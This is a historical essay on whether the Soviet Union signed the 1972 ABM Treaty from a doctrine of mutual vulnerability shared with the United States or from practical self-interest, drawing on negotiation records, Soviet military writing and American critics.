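# Did the ABM Treaty rest on a shared doctrine or on converging Soviet interests?

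## The treaty and what "accepting vulnerability" can mean

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range nuclear missiles. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and it stayed in force until June 2002. Although the two states were hostile, each gave up the option of shielding its national territory from the other's missiles.

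There are two competing explanations for why Moscow agreed to the treaty. One is that the two governments shared a doctrine, and both limited missile defenses because they believed such defenses make war or an arms race more likely. The other is that only their interests converged. Each preferred the limit to no limit, and the Soviet reasons may have been practical, such as the poor performance of Moscow's missile defense, the American lead in the technology and the cost of an arms race. Much of the argument depends on the claim that Moscow "accepted vulnerability", which can refer to at least three different beliefs.

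### What a missile defense does, and why it worries the other side

An ABM system consists of radars, computers and interceptor missiles meant to destroy incoming ballistic-missile warheads. A ballistic missile fires its engines for a few minutes and then coasts, so its path is predictable. Radars detect and track the warhead, computers calculate where it will be, and an interceptor flies to that point. The interceptors of the 1960s and 1970s carried nuclear charges because nobody could yet guide one accurately enough to rely on a direct hit.

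Such a system by itself kills nobody in the other country. The worry comes from how nuclear deterrence works. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, explained the reasoning in a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, which survives in abridged form as McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967). He said the United States deterred attack by keeping the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, even after absorbing a surprise first strike. This American planning standard, called assured destruction, required enough surviving forces to destroy an attacker's society. When both sides can do this, they live in mutual vulnerability, meaning each can devastate the other even if the other strikes first.

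McNamara put numbers on the standard. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each, and 400 of them delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. If the United States launched all 2,200, a Soviet defense would have to stop about 1,800, or four in five, to reduce the number that arrived to 400. A defense would matter more if the Soviet Union attacked first. If that attack destroyed three-quarters of the weapons before launch (a fraction invented for this example; McNamara denied that any such strike was in prospect), 550 would remain, and the defense would need to stop only 150.

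So a defense that is useless against a full attack may be quite useful against the forces that survive a first strike. An opponent who sees one being built has to consider how it could be combined with accurate offensive missiles, even if he doesn't believe anyone has planned to do so. This fear has persisted since the Cold War. American policy does not aim to defend the homeland against a Russian or Chinese nuclear attack, but the Carnegie Endowment (2021) reported that both Moscow and Beijing worry that future American defenses could negate their nuclear forces and leave them open to coercion.

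The combination is dangerous because of counterforce, meaning forces or plans aimed at the other side's weapons rather than its cities. McNamara himself had argued for something similar in a June 1962 address, which the Air & Space Forces Association republished as *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011). He said that if Moscow attacked NATO, the American goal should be to destroy the enemy's military forces, not its civilian population. He soon played the idea down. Counterforce became more practical in the following years with the development of the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), which puts several warheads on one missile and aims each at its own target. A MIRVed missile can threaten several enemy missiles in their silos at once. It also helps swamp a defense, since every missile that gets off the ground presents the interceptors with several targets.

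This led to a second objection to missile defenses, which concerned arms races rather than first strikes. In a passage of his San Francisco speech preserved in the University of Toronto Libraries' *18 September 1967*, McNamara described a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" in which a heavy American ABM system would give the Soviets a strong motive to add enough offensive missiles to cancel it out. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Congress much the same in June 1972. William Burr, who edited the declassified record of the negotiations, explains in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (2001) that nationwide defenses on both sides would create pressure to build more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and to fit more of them with MIRVs. The extra warheads would then create pressure for more ABM sites.

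The two objections are often raised together, but they are separate. A race in defenses could be ruinously expensive without tempting anyone to strike first, and a defense could make a crisis more dangerous even if the opponent were too poor to respond with more missiles.

### From the American proposal to the treaty

The Americans raised the idea of a limit. At the summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defenses were destabilizing. The National Security Archive (2021), which publishes declassified records, describes Kosygin as "bemused". According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Washington proposed strict limits on ABM systems that year. Moscow did not accept, and replied that any talks should also cover offensive arms. Washington agreed, and in July 1968 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the two governments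 would pursue limits on both.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. By then Nixon was president and had his own ABM program, Safeguard, with 12 planned sites. His message to the opening session, which The American Presidency Project reproduces, called the limitation of strategic arms a matter of "mutual interest". He could say this without implying that the two sides agreed on why arms should be limited.

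In 1970 the American delegation proposed letting each side defend only its national capital, an option American documents call NCA, for National Command Authority. The Soviets accepted, and according to NTI the Americans then tried to backtrack and asked for more sites. The talks then stalled over whether to cover offensive arms. Moscow now wanted an agreement on ABM systems alone, while Washington insisted on at least a start on offensive arms, so each government was defending roughly the position the other had held in 1967. Both sides were evidently flexible about whatever principles they had on the link between offense and defense when the bargaining required it.

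Secret contacts between Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador helped break the deadlock. On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced that they would work toward an ABM agreement together with some limits on offensive missiles. *SALT I, 1969–1972*, the documentary record published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, covers the preceding nine months under the heading "From Stalemate to Breakthrough". A year later Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive arms. The treaty entered into force on 3 October 1972.

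The core of the ABM Treaty is Article I, in which each government agreed not to deploy ABM systems to defend its country's territory and not to provide a base for such a defense. The full text is in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972). As exceptions, Article III allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, each with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors within a 150-kilometer radius. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that neither side could join them into a regional shield. Other articles restricted radars and banned sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems. How the negotiators defined these terms, and what they left open, matters more to later disputes than to the basic bargain.

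Two hundred interceptors in two small circular areas could not counter the forces that McNamara had described. As a result, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, a reference summary, each country leaves "unchallenged the penetration capability" of the other's retaliatory missiles.

The two governments tightened the limit in a protocol of 3 July 1974, under which each gave up one of its two sites. The Soviet Union kept the defense of Moscow, which it had started building in the 1960s, and the United States kept a site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, that protected ICBM silos. The Americans activated their site in October 1975 and shut it down within months because, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, they considered the running costs too high for so little protection. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal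 in December 2001, and the treaty lapsed on 13 June 2002.

### Recognition, preference and endorsement

The Arms Control Association also gives the usual account of the motive. It says the two sides "reasoned" that limits on defenses would reduce the need for new offensive weapons, and that vulnerability would then deter both from attacking first. That may be right, but the Soviet signature doesn't establish that Soviet leaders reasoned this way. "Accepting vulnerability" can refer to different beliefs, so it helps to name them separately.

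*Recognition* is a belief about the facts. A Soviet leader who held it knew that enough American weapons would survive and get through to wreck his country, whatever his own forces did.

*Preference* means that a leader would rather stay exposed to attack than enter a race in which both sides build defenses, even if he dislikes being exposed. A Soviet leader might have expected the Americans to win the race, the Soviet economy to suffer from it, or both countries to end up just as exposed as before, with many more missiles pointed at them.

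*Endorsement* is the much stronger view that the vulnerability of both societies is desirable because it restrains both governments, and that this principle should govern offensive forces too. A government that believed this would want no more weapons than retaliation requires and would avoid weapons designed to destroy the other side's retaliatory missiles in their silos.

Signing the treaty is good evidence of preference, at least at the time of signing. Preference requires much less than endorsement but more than recognition, since a leader who knows that he cannot escape retaliation this year may still fund research that could let him escape it in fifteen years.

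Shared doctrine, in the sense defined above, falls between the last two. A Soviet leader who preferred the limit because he thought defenses on either side would feed an arms race shared McNamara's reason, even if he then ordered a new generation of counterforce missiles. A leader who preferred it only because the American system would be better than his own did not share that reason. In the preamble they signed in 1972, both governments did give a common reason, which was that limits on ABM systems would help to curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war. They did not call vulnerability desirable there. Evidence that Moscow never endorsed vulnerability is therefore weaker evidence against a shared doctrine than it looks, and much of the American debate treated endorsing vulnerability and sharing the doctrine as the same thing.

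A few years after the treaty, American intelligence analysts distinguished between Soviet recognition of mutual vulnerability and Soviet endorsement of it. George Bush's *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence* forwarded NIE 11-4-77, a National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet strategic objectives. The agencies agreed in it that the Soviets had "never accepted the concept of mutual assured destruction", which the agencies took to imply that some finite level of force is enough for deterrence. But they judged that the Soviets did recognize mutual deterrence "as a present reality" that would be very hard to alter. Nine years later, a CIA estimate (1986) also judged that the Soviets did not endorse mutual vulnerability as a desirable basis for stability, though they appreciated how destructive a nuclear war would be and strongly sought to avoid one.

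These two judgments are consistent, because a government may be certain that it would suffer terribly in a war and still conclude that it should work hard to suffer less. On the agencies' reading, Soviet military doctrine prescribed roughly this. It called for forces able to fight, survive and win a nuclear war, and it treated such forces as the best deterrent. It also drew no firm line between offense and defense, because missiles that destroy enemy missiles on the ground reduce the damage at home just as interceptors do. A government that thinks this way can give up most of its interceptors and still pursue the aim of limiting damage through counterforce. Proof that it expected retaliation therefore doesn't show whether it approved of being exposed to it.

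These estimates are evidence of what Americans thought the Soviets believed, not evidence from Moscow. Bush wrote in his covering note that "very little hard evidence" was available on Soviet objectives for strategic forces. The agencies also disagreed about how permanent the Soviets thought their vulnerability was. Some analysts held that Soviet leaders saw a war-winning capability as a practical goal and ABM research as one means to it. Others held that Soviet leaders had no realistic expectation of ever achieving that capability. A government could therefore recognize its vulnerability as a fact about the present or as a permanent condition of the nuclear age, and only the second view would give it a lasting reason to stay in a treaty.

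### Why "it does not work" settles so little

Much of the evidence about Soviet motives concerns doubts that missile defense would work. These doubts are evidence that the Soviets recognized their vulnerability, but they fit both explanations of the treaty. If defenses fail against a serious attack, a purely self-interested government has good reason to stop paying for its own and to accept a ban that also restricts a richer rival whose engineers might do better. A government that thinks defenses are dangerous can start from the same technical finding and conclude that, since a defense will not save anyone, it can only make the other side build more missiles.

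American officials mixed the arguments freely. The Office of the Historian describes McNamara as skeptical of the efficacy, expense and deterrent value of Nike-X, the ABM system the US Army was then developing. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, the arguments are almost impossible to separate. He wrote that an American deployment would force the Soviet Union to respond with more offensive weapons, so the damage from a Soviet attack would not decrease "in any meaningful sense". On this reasoning the defense fails because the opponent reacts, and it would fail even if the interceptor performed perfectly on the test range.

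A Soviet general's complaint that the Moscow system was a waste of money does not place him in one camp, since even the architect of the American case does not fit neatly into one. It would help to know whether the general would still want the limit if the defense worked. An official whose only objection is technical should change his mind when the technology improves, but one who believes that defenses provoke arms races or tempt governments to strike first should keep objecting, even to his own side's defenses. Fear of the other side's defenses is weak evidence of that belief, because any government that relies on retaliation has reason to dislike them, whatever its theory of stability.

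## The view that Soviet leaders came to accept mutual vulnerability

Those who believe that Moscow came to share McNamara's view of missile defense have to show that Soviet officials who had thought a missile shield plainly good came to think that shields, including their own, feed an arms race or weaken deterrence. A good deal of evidence supports such a change. In the mid-1960s senior Soviets rejected the American argument almost every time they heard it, and in 1972 their government signed a treaty whose preamble contains a version of that argument.

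### Soviet confidence in defense before 1968

Much of what Soviet officials said early on about missile defense was boasting. The CIA's *Soviet Statements on Strategic Defensive Missile Systems* (1967) lists their statements since 1960. In 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and his defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, still said that nothing could stop a ballistic missile. But in October 1961 Malinovsky told a party congress that the Soviet Union had solved the problem of destroying missiles in flight, and other officers repeated the claim for years. Khrushchev said in 1962 that Soviet interceptors could hit a fly in space.

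The CIA cautioned that Moscow often tailored such claims for propaganda, and the claims conflict. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov wrote in the newspaper *Izvestia* on 7 November 1963 that Soviet weapons could intercept any enemy missile. Ten days later, in the same newspaper, Marshal Nikolai Krylov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wrote that no existing defense could ward off a missile attack and that Soviet rockets would always get through. These statements are weak evidence of what either marshal thought a real interceptor could do.

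In June 1964 Soviet delegates told a joint American-Soviet study group on disarmament that their government was firmly committed to an ABM system, and that "the defense can catch up with the offense". That October Major General Nikolai Talensky argued publicly for missile defense in a Soviet foreign-affairs journal. He wrote that new weapons had often been most effective before anyone found a way to counter them, and he expected the same of nuclear missiles. He argued that an effective defense would make a peaceful country safer and help to restrain an aggressor. He also attacked mutual deterrence, arguing that a state that relies on it alone depends on the goodwill and designs of its enemy, which is "a highly subjective and indefinite factor".

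Talensky had attended Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear weapons unofficially, so he was familiar with Western thinking. But he did not want Soviet survival to depend on a decision in Washington. This is a serious objection to assured destruction, and many Americans have made it since.

In private, Soviet officers made more modest claims about missile defense. In late 1966, Marshal Matvei Zakharov, chief of the General Staff, told the American army attaché that the Soviet Union was deploying an ABM system, and that an opponent could partly overcome it, like any other defense. He added that, given the missiles on both sides, neither country could fully protect itself, so neither could seriously consider attacking the other. This is close to a textbook statement of mutual vulnerability, and Zakharov apparently saw no conflict between it and the ABM deployment.

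General Pavel Batov said in January 1967 that the high command unanimously considered an ABM system essential and had recommended deployment three or four years earlier. He said that no system would give complete protection, but that one would make the attacker's task harder and guarantee that part of the Soviet retaliatory force survived. Protecting the retaliatory force is an argument from deterrence, and the Nixon administration later used it when it placed the first Safeguard sites near missile silos.

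By early 1967, Soviet officers already accepted that retaliation deters, but not that their own defenses would provoke the other side or make war more likely. When the American attaché asked Major General Chernyshev, Zakharov's executive officer, about a possible agreement on ABM systems, Chernyshev thought there could hardly be one because Soviet deployment was already well advanced. He added that perhaps "the political people" could reach some agreement, but he didn't think so.

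Two weeks later Kosygin, the most senior of the political figures, gave a similar answer in public. Asked about missile defense at a press conference in London on 9 February 1967, he said that a system for preventing attack was not a cause of the arms race. He said it might cost more than an offensive system, but was meant to save lives, not take them. He made the same argument at Glassboro in June to McNamara, who later recalled an angry Kosygin telling him that defense was moral and offense immoral.

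Kosygin's answer makes the later change easier to measure because he denied that defenses drive arms races at all, rather than saying that the price was too high or that American interceptors worried him more than Soviet ones. Five years later, his government signed a text affirming that defenses do drive arms races.

### An American idea and its route to Moscow

The political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992) gives the most developed explanation of this reversal in *The emergence of cooperation*. In his evolutionary account, experts produce new ideas about nuclear weapons, governments select some of them, and the selected ideas persist and spread to other countries. He begins from the fact that the superpowers had never fought a nuclear war. Their leaders couldn't learn from experience how a missile defense would affect a crisis or an arms race, so their expectations depended on experts' theories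 and models.

These experts were American, and they made up what Adler calls an epistemic community, a network of people with a recognized claim to policy-relevant knowledge who share certain values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy project. Some were physicists and engineers who had worked in wartime laboratories and on government advisory committees. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, directed the staff of the Gaither study, a government review of American defenses in the late 1950s. He wrote that the work convinced him that no defense effort, however large, could prevent enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war so long as the Soviet Union tried to match American efforts. Others were economists and strategists such as Thomas Schelling, who worked out how two enemies might take reciprocal steps to make their forces less tempting to attack.

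Adler describes the community as several factions that partly agreed with one another and opposed common rivals, including strategists interested in fighting and winning a nuclear war. Most senior American officers found the new theories odd because they seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not even target Soviet forces.

According to Adler, the American government then chose the community's ideas as its basis for negotiating with Moscow. The ideas also spread to the Soviet Union, partly through unofficial meetings of scientists, and the two governments eventually embodied them in the ABM Treaty. At the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued in a paper that missile defenses would feed the arms race. Americans and Soviets discussed the same question in smaller meetings throughout the decade.

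If Adler is right, doctrine and interests are harder to separate than people debating the treaty assume. Whether a race to build missile defenses would hurt the Soviet Union depended on how the Americans would respond to Soviet interceptors and how many warheads would still get through. A Soviet leader needed some theory about this before he could judge his country's interests, though the theory need not have changed his goals. *Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, James Greenburg's 1995 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, sets out to explain how the two governments reached agreement "despite their dissimilar goals". Adler can accept that their goals differed, provided that both governments had come to share a belief about the effects of missile defenses.

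Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a study of contacts between Soviet and Western scientists and activists, offers an account of how ideas discussed at their meetings could reach the Politburo. He argues that the centralized Soviet system gave outsiders few points of entry, and that a scientist without access to the leadership could achieve very little. But a leader who accepted an idea could make it policy without first winning over a legislature or the public. The Soviet participants in the meetings on missile defense included people with at least some access, such as the physicists Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, who was a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

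Some Soviet scientists came to argue for a limit on missile defenses. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, suggested a moratorium in an essay that reached Western newspapers in 1968. He thought neither country could gain a safe first strike by building missile defenses. A moratorium, he argued, would show a wish to preserve the existing balance without extending the arms race to systems he considered senselessly expensive. The essay combines arguments about stability and cost, much as McNamara's memoranda do. It shows that a Soviet scientist with inside knowledge of nuclear weapons could hold the doctrine sincerely. But the Soviet authorities removed Sakharov from secret work after the essay appeared abroad, so his views are weak evidence of what the leadership believed.

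### Who heard the argument and who decided

The formation of the American community is the best-supported part of this history. The evidence that Soviet scientists carried the argument into Soviet policy is much weaker, partly because of the timing. The June 1964 remark that defense could catch up with offense came from Soviet delegates at one of the meetings that supposedly brought the American argument to Moscow. Talensky published his defense of ABM systems four months later. By Batov's account, the high command was still unanimous early in 1967, and Kosygin rejected the argument twice that year. The first three years of exposure to the American argument therefore had no visible effect on policy.

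This does not refute Adler. New ideas often take years to win acceptance, and scientists may first have had to persuade each other. The change became visible in June 1968, when the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that Moscow was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive systems. But between Glassboro and Gromyko's announcement, McNamara had also announced, in his San Francisco speech of September 1967, that the United States would build a light ABM system, aimed mainly at China. From then on, Soviet officials had to weigh their own defenses against a real American program. Soviet leaders would have shifted at about this time whether they were persuaded by argument or were reassessing the competition.

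It is also unclear how much of the argument Soviet leaders needed to learn from the United States. In February 1963 Colonel General Vladimir Tolubko wrote in the Soviet army newspaper that "any action gives rise to counteraction", and that offensive missiles had been bound to produce weapons against them. Soviet marshals also publicized missiles that could defeat those weapons. Krylov wrote in February 1964 that "global" missiles, which could approach a target from any direction, nullified an enemy's antimissile defense. Soviet officers thus described the main elements of McNamara's action-reaction phenomenon, with some pride, more than three years before his speech.

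Soviet officers had not concluded that both sides would do better to stop. American experts may have supplied that conclusion, and a Soviet physicist may have taken it home from a Pugwash meeting. This would still be influence, though narrower than teaching the Soviets how offense and defense interact.

Even if physicists were persuaded, the Politburo decided Soviet policy, and the armed forces and defense industries controlled most of the information it would have used. An anecdote in *Cold Dawn* (1973), John Newhouse's history of the talks, suggests how tight this control was. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior officer on the Soviet delegation, took an American delegate aside and suggested that the Americans need not discuss details of Soviet weapons in front of his civilian colleagues. If Soviet diplomats did not know what weapons their own country had, the views of Soviet academics are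 an uncertain guide to the reasoning of those who did. Evangelista's argument about access applies here too. For ideas to spread as Adler describes, someone who had accepted them must have persuaded someone who could act on them, and attendance at conferences shows only that the ideas were available.

### What Soviet officers wrote for each other

Raymond Garthoff looked for Soviet acceptance of mutual deterrence among Soviet military writers, who seemed least likely to profess it. He was executive secretary of the American SALT delegation and had studied Soviet military writing for years. His *Mutual Deterrence and Strategic Arms Limitation in Soviet Policy* (1978) drew on *Military Thought*, a journal that the Soviet General Staff restricted to its own officers, so its contributors had no obvious reason to reassure Americans.

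Garthoff concluded that Soviet political and military leaders had accepted mutual deterrence by the time the talks began, though they seldom used the American term for it and wrote instead about the certainty of a crushing retaliatory strike. He read the passages about fighting and winning a nuclear war as preparation for the case in which deterrence failed. Preparing for that case is an officer's job, and an army that tells its officers they can achieve nothing in a war will have trouble with discipline and morale. The political leadership could still regard such a war as a catastrophe to be avoided by almost any means.

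In a 1969 article in *Military Thought* that Garthoff cites, Major General V. I. Zemskov came close to the American argument about missile defense. He wrote that the nuclear balance could break down if one side built a highly effective missile defense while the other lagged far behind. Zemskov therefore accepted that a defense can make war more likely by weakening retaliation. His position goes beyond Zakharov's statement to the American attaché that each side could destroy the other, and it contradicts Kosygin's claim that a defensive system is simply a means of saving lives.

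But Zemskov was worried about a change in the balance that favored the imperialist countries. He did not warn that an effective Soviet defense would frighten the Americans into something rash. His article is good evidence that Soviet officers understood how one country's missile defense could undermine another's deterrent, but much weaker evidence that they objected to both sides having defenses.

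Critics of this reading denied that the Soviet military had accepted even that much of the Western outlook. The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* presents a version of this objection that was common around 1980. According to this version, Soviet doctrine and forces both showed that the military had never accepted the basic Western premises of the 1960s and 1970s. Moscow did not acknowledge that mutual vulnerability was necessary, or that deterrence and defense could conflict.

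The critics have a strong case that Soviet officers did not endorse vulnerability, since Garthoff's sources don't show them praising it. But the critics overstate their case on the conflict between deterrence and defense, because Zemskov described one instance of that conflict in the army's own journal three years before the treaty. Their objection also concerns the military, and Chernyshev had already distinguished the officers, who thought it their duty to defend the country, from the political people who might make a deal. The Politburo could have accepted the argument even if much of the officer corps did not.

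### What Semenov said in Helsinki

Soviet officials first stated the new position to Americans at length in the opening round of SALT, in November and December 1969. Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet delegation. According to Garthoff, who was present, the Soviets read a prepared statement that a side could still deliver a crushing reply after suffering a first attack, so starting a war would amount to suicide. According to Burr's summary of a report that Kissinger sent to Nixon in January 1970, Semenov also said he worried that ABM systems were destabilizing.

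Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, gives a fuller version in his memoir *Doubletalk* (1980). Smith recalls Semenov saying that people had once considered missile defense humane and had asked only whether it would work. Semenov said it had later become clear that such systems could stimulate the arms race, and could be destabilizing because they cast doubt on whether the side under attack could retaliate.

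Semenov's statement is the most direct support for this view in the record before the treaty. He described the old Soviet position in terms that match Kosygin's remarks in London, said that the Soviets no longer held it, and cited both American objections to missile defense. He applied these objections to missile defenses in general, whereas Zemskov saw a danger only in defenses in imperialist hands.

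He was, however, speaking to Americans, whose reasoning was easy to learn. McNamara had explained his to Kosygin in person and then publicly in San Francisco, and the American delegation came prepared to explain it again. The State Department's *Paper A-5, Strategic Considerations* (1969), a negotiating paper cabled to Helsinki as the talks opened, told delegates to use any early discussion of strategy for two purposes. They were to set out elements of American strategic thinking as a foundation for later talks, and to learn as much as they could about Soviet planning and how seriously Moscow took arms control. Delegates trying to do both would have trouble telling whether a Soviet statement reflected an existing belief or repeated what Americans had told them. The Soviet statement on retaliation was a prepared text, so Semenov's delegation was not merely improvising from what it had heard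 that week, but the Soviets had had two years to study McNamara's speech.

The Soviets also stood to gain from talking this way. Nixon's Safeguard program had survived the Senate in August 1969 only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie, and its opponents were already saying that missile defenses fed the arms race. If Moscow appeared to agree with them, the program would be harder to defend. Burr reports that in April 1970 Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird and Helmut Sonnenfeldt of Kissinger's staff worried that news of Moscow's interest in strict limits would leak and damage Safeguard in Congress. The talks were confidential, so Semenov could not count on reaching American senators. But the Soviet position did eventually leak, and he would not have needed to believe the doctrine to see that voicing it could weaken support for Safeguard.

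Kissinger and Nixon gave Semenov's statements little weight. Kissinger told the president that the Soviets most likely preferred a limited system to protect against attacks by third countries. Nixon wrote in the margin: "This is what they will insist on." They were wrong. Within months the Soviets showed interest in limiting missile defenses to the two capitals, and they held to that position. Burr says that Kissinger had not realized the Soviets were drawing back from an interest in missile defense that dated to the 1940s and 1950s.

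Semenov's words thus proved a better guide to Soviet policy than the White House had assumed when it discounted them. That counts against the idea that they were meant to hide a large Soviet ABM program. It does not establish his reasons, because a government that wanted strict limits for other reasons would have found the language of stability equally convenient.

The two governments may also have shared a motive that is not evident from what either said about missile defense. James Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the search for strategic stability cannot by itself explain how the arms talks began or how they proceeded. He sees the agreements of the 1960s and early 1970s as part of a wider effort to prevent war by containing problems that worried both superpowers, such as the future of Germany, the spread of nuclear weapons and the restlessness of their own allies.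 American officials gradually learned through diplomatic contact that Soviet leaders shared many of these worries.

Cameron's evidence is mostly about American policymakers, so it can't show what moved the Politburo in 1972. But it does show why it is risky to infer a shared theory of missile defense when two rivals praise stability and then cooperate. Both might have wanted a calmer rivalry and found interceptors convenient to limit.

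### The preamble and the ban on nationwide defense

The treaty's preamble is the only statement of reasons that both governments formally adopted, so it is the natural place to look for a shared doctrine. It calls limits on ABM systems "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms", which Kosygin had denied in London.

The preamble's wording is nonetheless weak evidence of a shared doctrine. The two governments did not explain how limits on defenses would reduce the risk of war. They did not mention retaliation or first strikes, and a reader could agree with every line without knowing about assured destruction. The governments also listed other considerations, including better conditions for further talks, the relaxation of international tension and their obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. These fit Cameron's account at least as well as Adler's.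 Negotiators tend to choose preamble language that each side can accept for its own purposes, and since a preamble imposes no separate duties, a government gives up little by agreeing to generous wording.

The objection that talk of stability is easy therefore applies to the preamble as well as to Semenov's statements. Moscow could say that defenses are destabilizing while giving up almost nothing, and saying so might weaken an American program, so it would have had reason to say it whether or not it was sincere.

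Defenders of the view reply that Moscow did more than talk. Burr records that the Soviets proposed an explicit ban on nationwide missile defenses and that the Americans readily accepted it. By his summary, the American draft of July 1971 dealt with particular items: permitted sites, radars, test launchers, mobile systems, and antiaircraft missiles that might be upgraded to intercept warheads. The ban, which became Article I, is a general rule that bound the Soviet Union as tightly as the United States.

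This was a real concession in principle. The Soviet high command had pressed for missile defense since about 1963, and official spokesmen had told the public for a decade that such a defense was possible and good. A government that still hoped to cover the whole country would have done better to negotiate only over numbers, which are easier to revise when technology improves. By proposing the rule, Moscow gave up the nationwide defense that Talensky had recommended, at least while it stayed in the treaty.

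But Moscow also had a practical reason to want a ban on territorial defense. Safeguard was meant to give the whole United States some protection against a small attack, and its first sites could have served as the foundation for something larger. In March 1971 Nixon had his delegation propose four American sites to the Soviets' one, partly, Burr explains, to make Moscow worry that Washington would turn Safeguard into an area defense. A Soviet government with that worry would want to ban both a territorial defense and the "base" for one. The less likely Moscow was to build a nationwide defense of its own, the less it gave up by accepting the ban, even though the ban bound both sides equally.

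The reply therefore shows that Soviet talk was not empty, but it does not show that Soviet leaders accepted mutual vulnerability. The Soviet proposal is stronger evidence of what they wanted than anything Semenov said, but a leader who expected the American defense to be better than the Soviet one could have made it as readily as a leader who thought all nationwide defenses were dangerous.

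## The view that Moscow signed to avoid a race it expected to lose

Several American critics of the treaty argued that Soviet leaders gave up interceptors because the United States was ahead in the technology and because offensive missiles were a better use of Soviet money. This explanation did not attribute any theory of stability to Moscow. In the critics' account, Soviet leaders still believed that a country should limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war.

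### The 1972 hearing

One of these critics, William Van Cleave, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, had advised the American SALT delegation from 1969 to 1971 while working in the office of the secretary of defense. He testified to two Senate committees on 25 July 1972, two months after the signing. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *International Negotiation* (1973) includes his testimony to both.

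Van Cleave said that American officials had prepared for SALT by studying possible limits in great technical detail, and that they expected the Soviets, faced with the same physics and arithmetic, to reach similar conclusions. He said they assumed that both governments wanted "strategic stability as defined by U.S. strategic and arms control concepts". He thought the Soviets saw the talks as another competition in which each side tries to gain at the other's expense. He also distrusted private hints of Soviet agreement, because the reports of them came from American delegates, who he thought tended to hear what they hoped to hear.

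His evidence was mainly what the Soviets had built and what they had bargained for. When the talks began in the fall of 1969, the Soviets had perhaps 1,300 missile launchers on land and at sea, while the Americans had about 1,700. By May 1971 the Soviets had about 2,000. American officials had predicted several times that this growth would level off, because they could not see why a country that only wanted to be able to retaliate would need so many missiles.

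In the summer of 1970 the Soviets turned down an American package that combined ABM limits with equal ceilings on offensive missiles. The ABM-only treaty they wanted instead would have ended the planned Safeguard deployment while Soviet missile construction continued.

The Soviet choice of what to defend also fits Van Cleave's account rather well. In the American theory of stability, defending missile silos is fairly harmless because it helps retaliatory forces survive and leaves cities exposed, while defending cities is more dangerous. Yet for much of the talks Moscow wanted to limit each side to defending its capital and resisted the American wish to defend silos. (Van Cleave pointed out that the Moscow system might cover some 300 Soviet ICBMs anyway.) A government that planned to attack American silos would have had this preference, but so would one that wanted to keep its existing defense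 or feared that the silo sites were the start of a national system.

Van Cleave testified as an opponent of the agreements, and Senator Henry Jackson, who shared his doubts, asked him leading questions. Van Cleave could not discuss in open session what Soviet delegates had said in the talks. His main claim was also broader than the question about ABM systems. Asked whether the Soviets accepted a simple doctrine of assured destruction, he said that nothing in their literature, their forces or the record of the past two years suggested that they did. His answer is evidence that Moscow did not endorse the doctrine, but it does not settle whether Moscow thought that interceptors feed an arms race.

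Jackson asked Van Cleave whether the Soviets would have deployed a nationwide missile defense within five years without an agreement. Van Cleave said he didn't see how they could have, although he believed they were more interested in defense than the Americans were and doubted that SALT had changed that. If he was right, Moscow gave up something it could not have had before 1977 anyway. In return, the Americans gave up most of a 12-site program that Congress had already begun to fund.

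### A treaty without a common doctrine

Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, made the best-known version of the doctrinal part of this argument. In 1976 he had led Team B, a group of outside experts who reviewed the CIA's estimates of Soviet strategy. In a July 1977 article in *Commentary*, he argued that the Soviet military thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. He listed defense among the main elements of Soviet strategy, along with preemption, numerical superiority, counterforce targeting and the combined use of all the armed services. A government with this strategy could trade interceptors that worked badly for accurate missiles without changing any of its important views.

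Fritz Ermarth, an intelligence analyst who served on President Jimmy Carter's National Security Council staff, made a more cautious comparison in the journal *International Security* in 1978. He warned against assuming that Soviet strategists had an equivalent of the American idea of stability, in which neither side gains by striking first or feels pressure to add forces. American analysts could treat that balance as a technical condition and ask whether a given weapon disturbed it, while Soviet strategists tended to see the nuclear balance as part of a wider political and military contest. Moscow could therefore have signed an agreement that Americans called stabilizing without considering its effect on stability.

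Neither argument explains why the Soviets would want this particular treaty. Colin Gray, a British-born strategist, gave a motive in *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982). He wrote that the treaty closed off a high-technology competition in which the Soviet Union was "close to a decade behind the United States". He also thought Americans had misunderstood what Safeguard threatened. Soviet missiles could still have destroyed American cities, but an effective defense of American silos would have upset Soviet plans to destroy the missiles in them. On his reading, the treaty helped Soviet planners keep a counterforce strategy that American stability theorists condemned.

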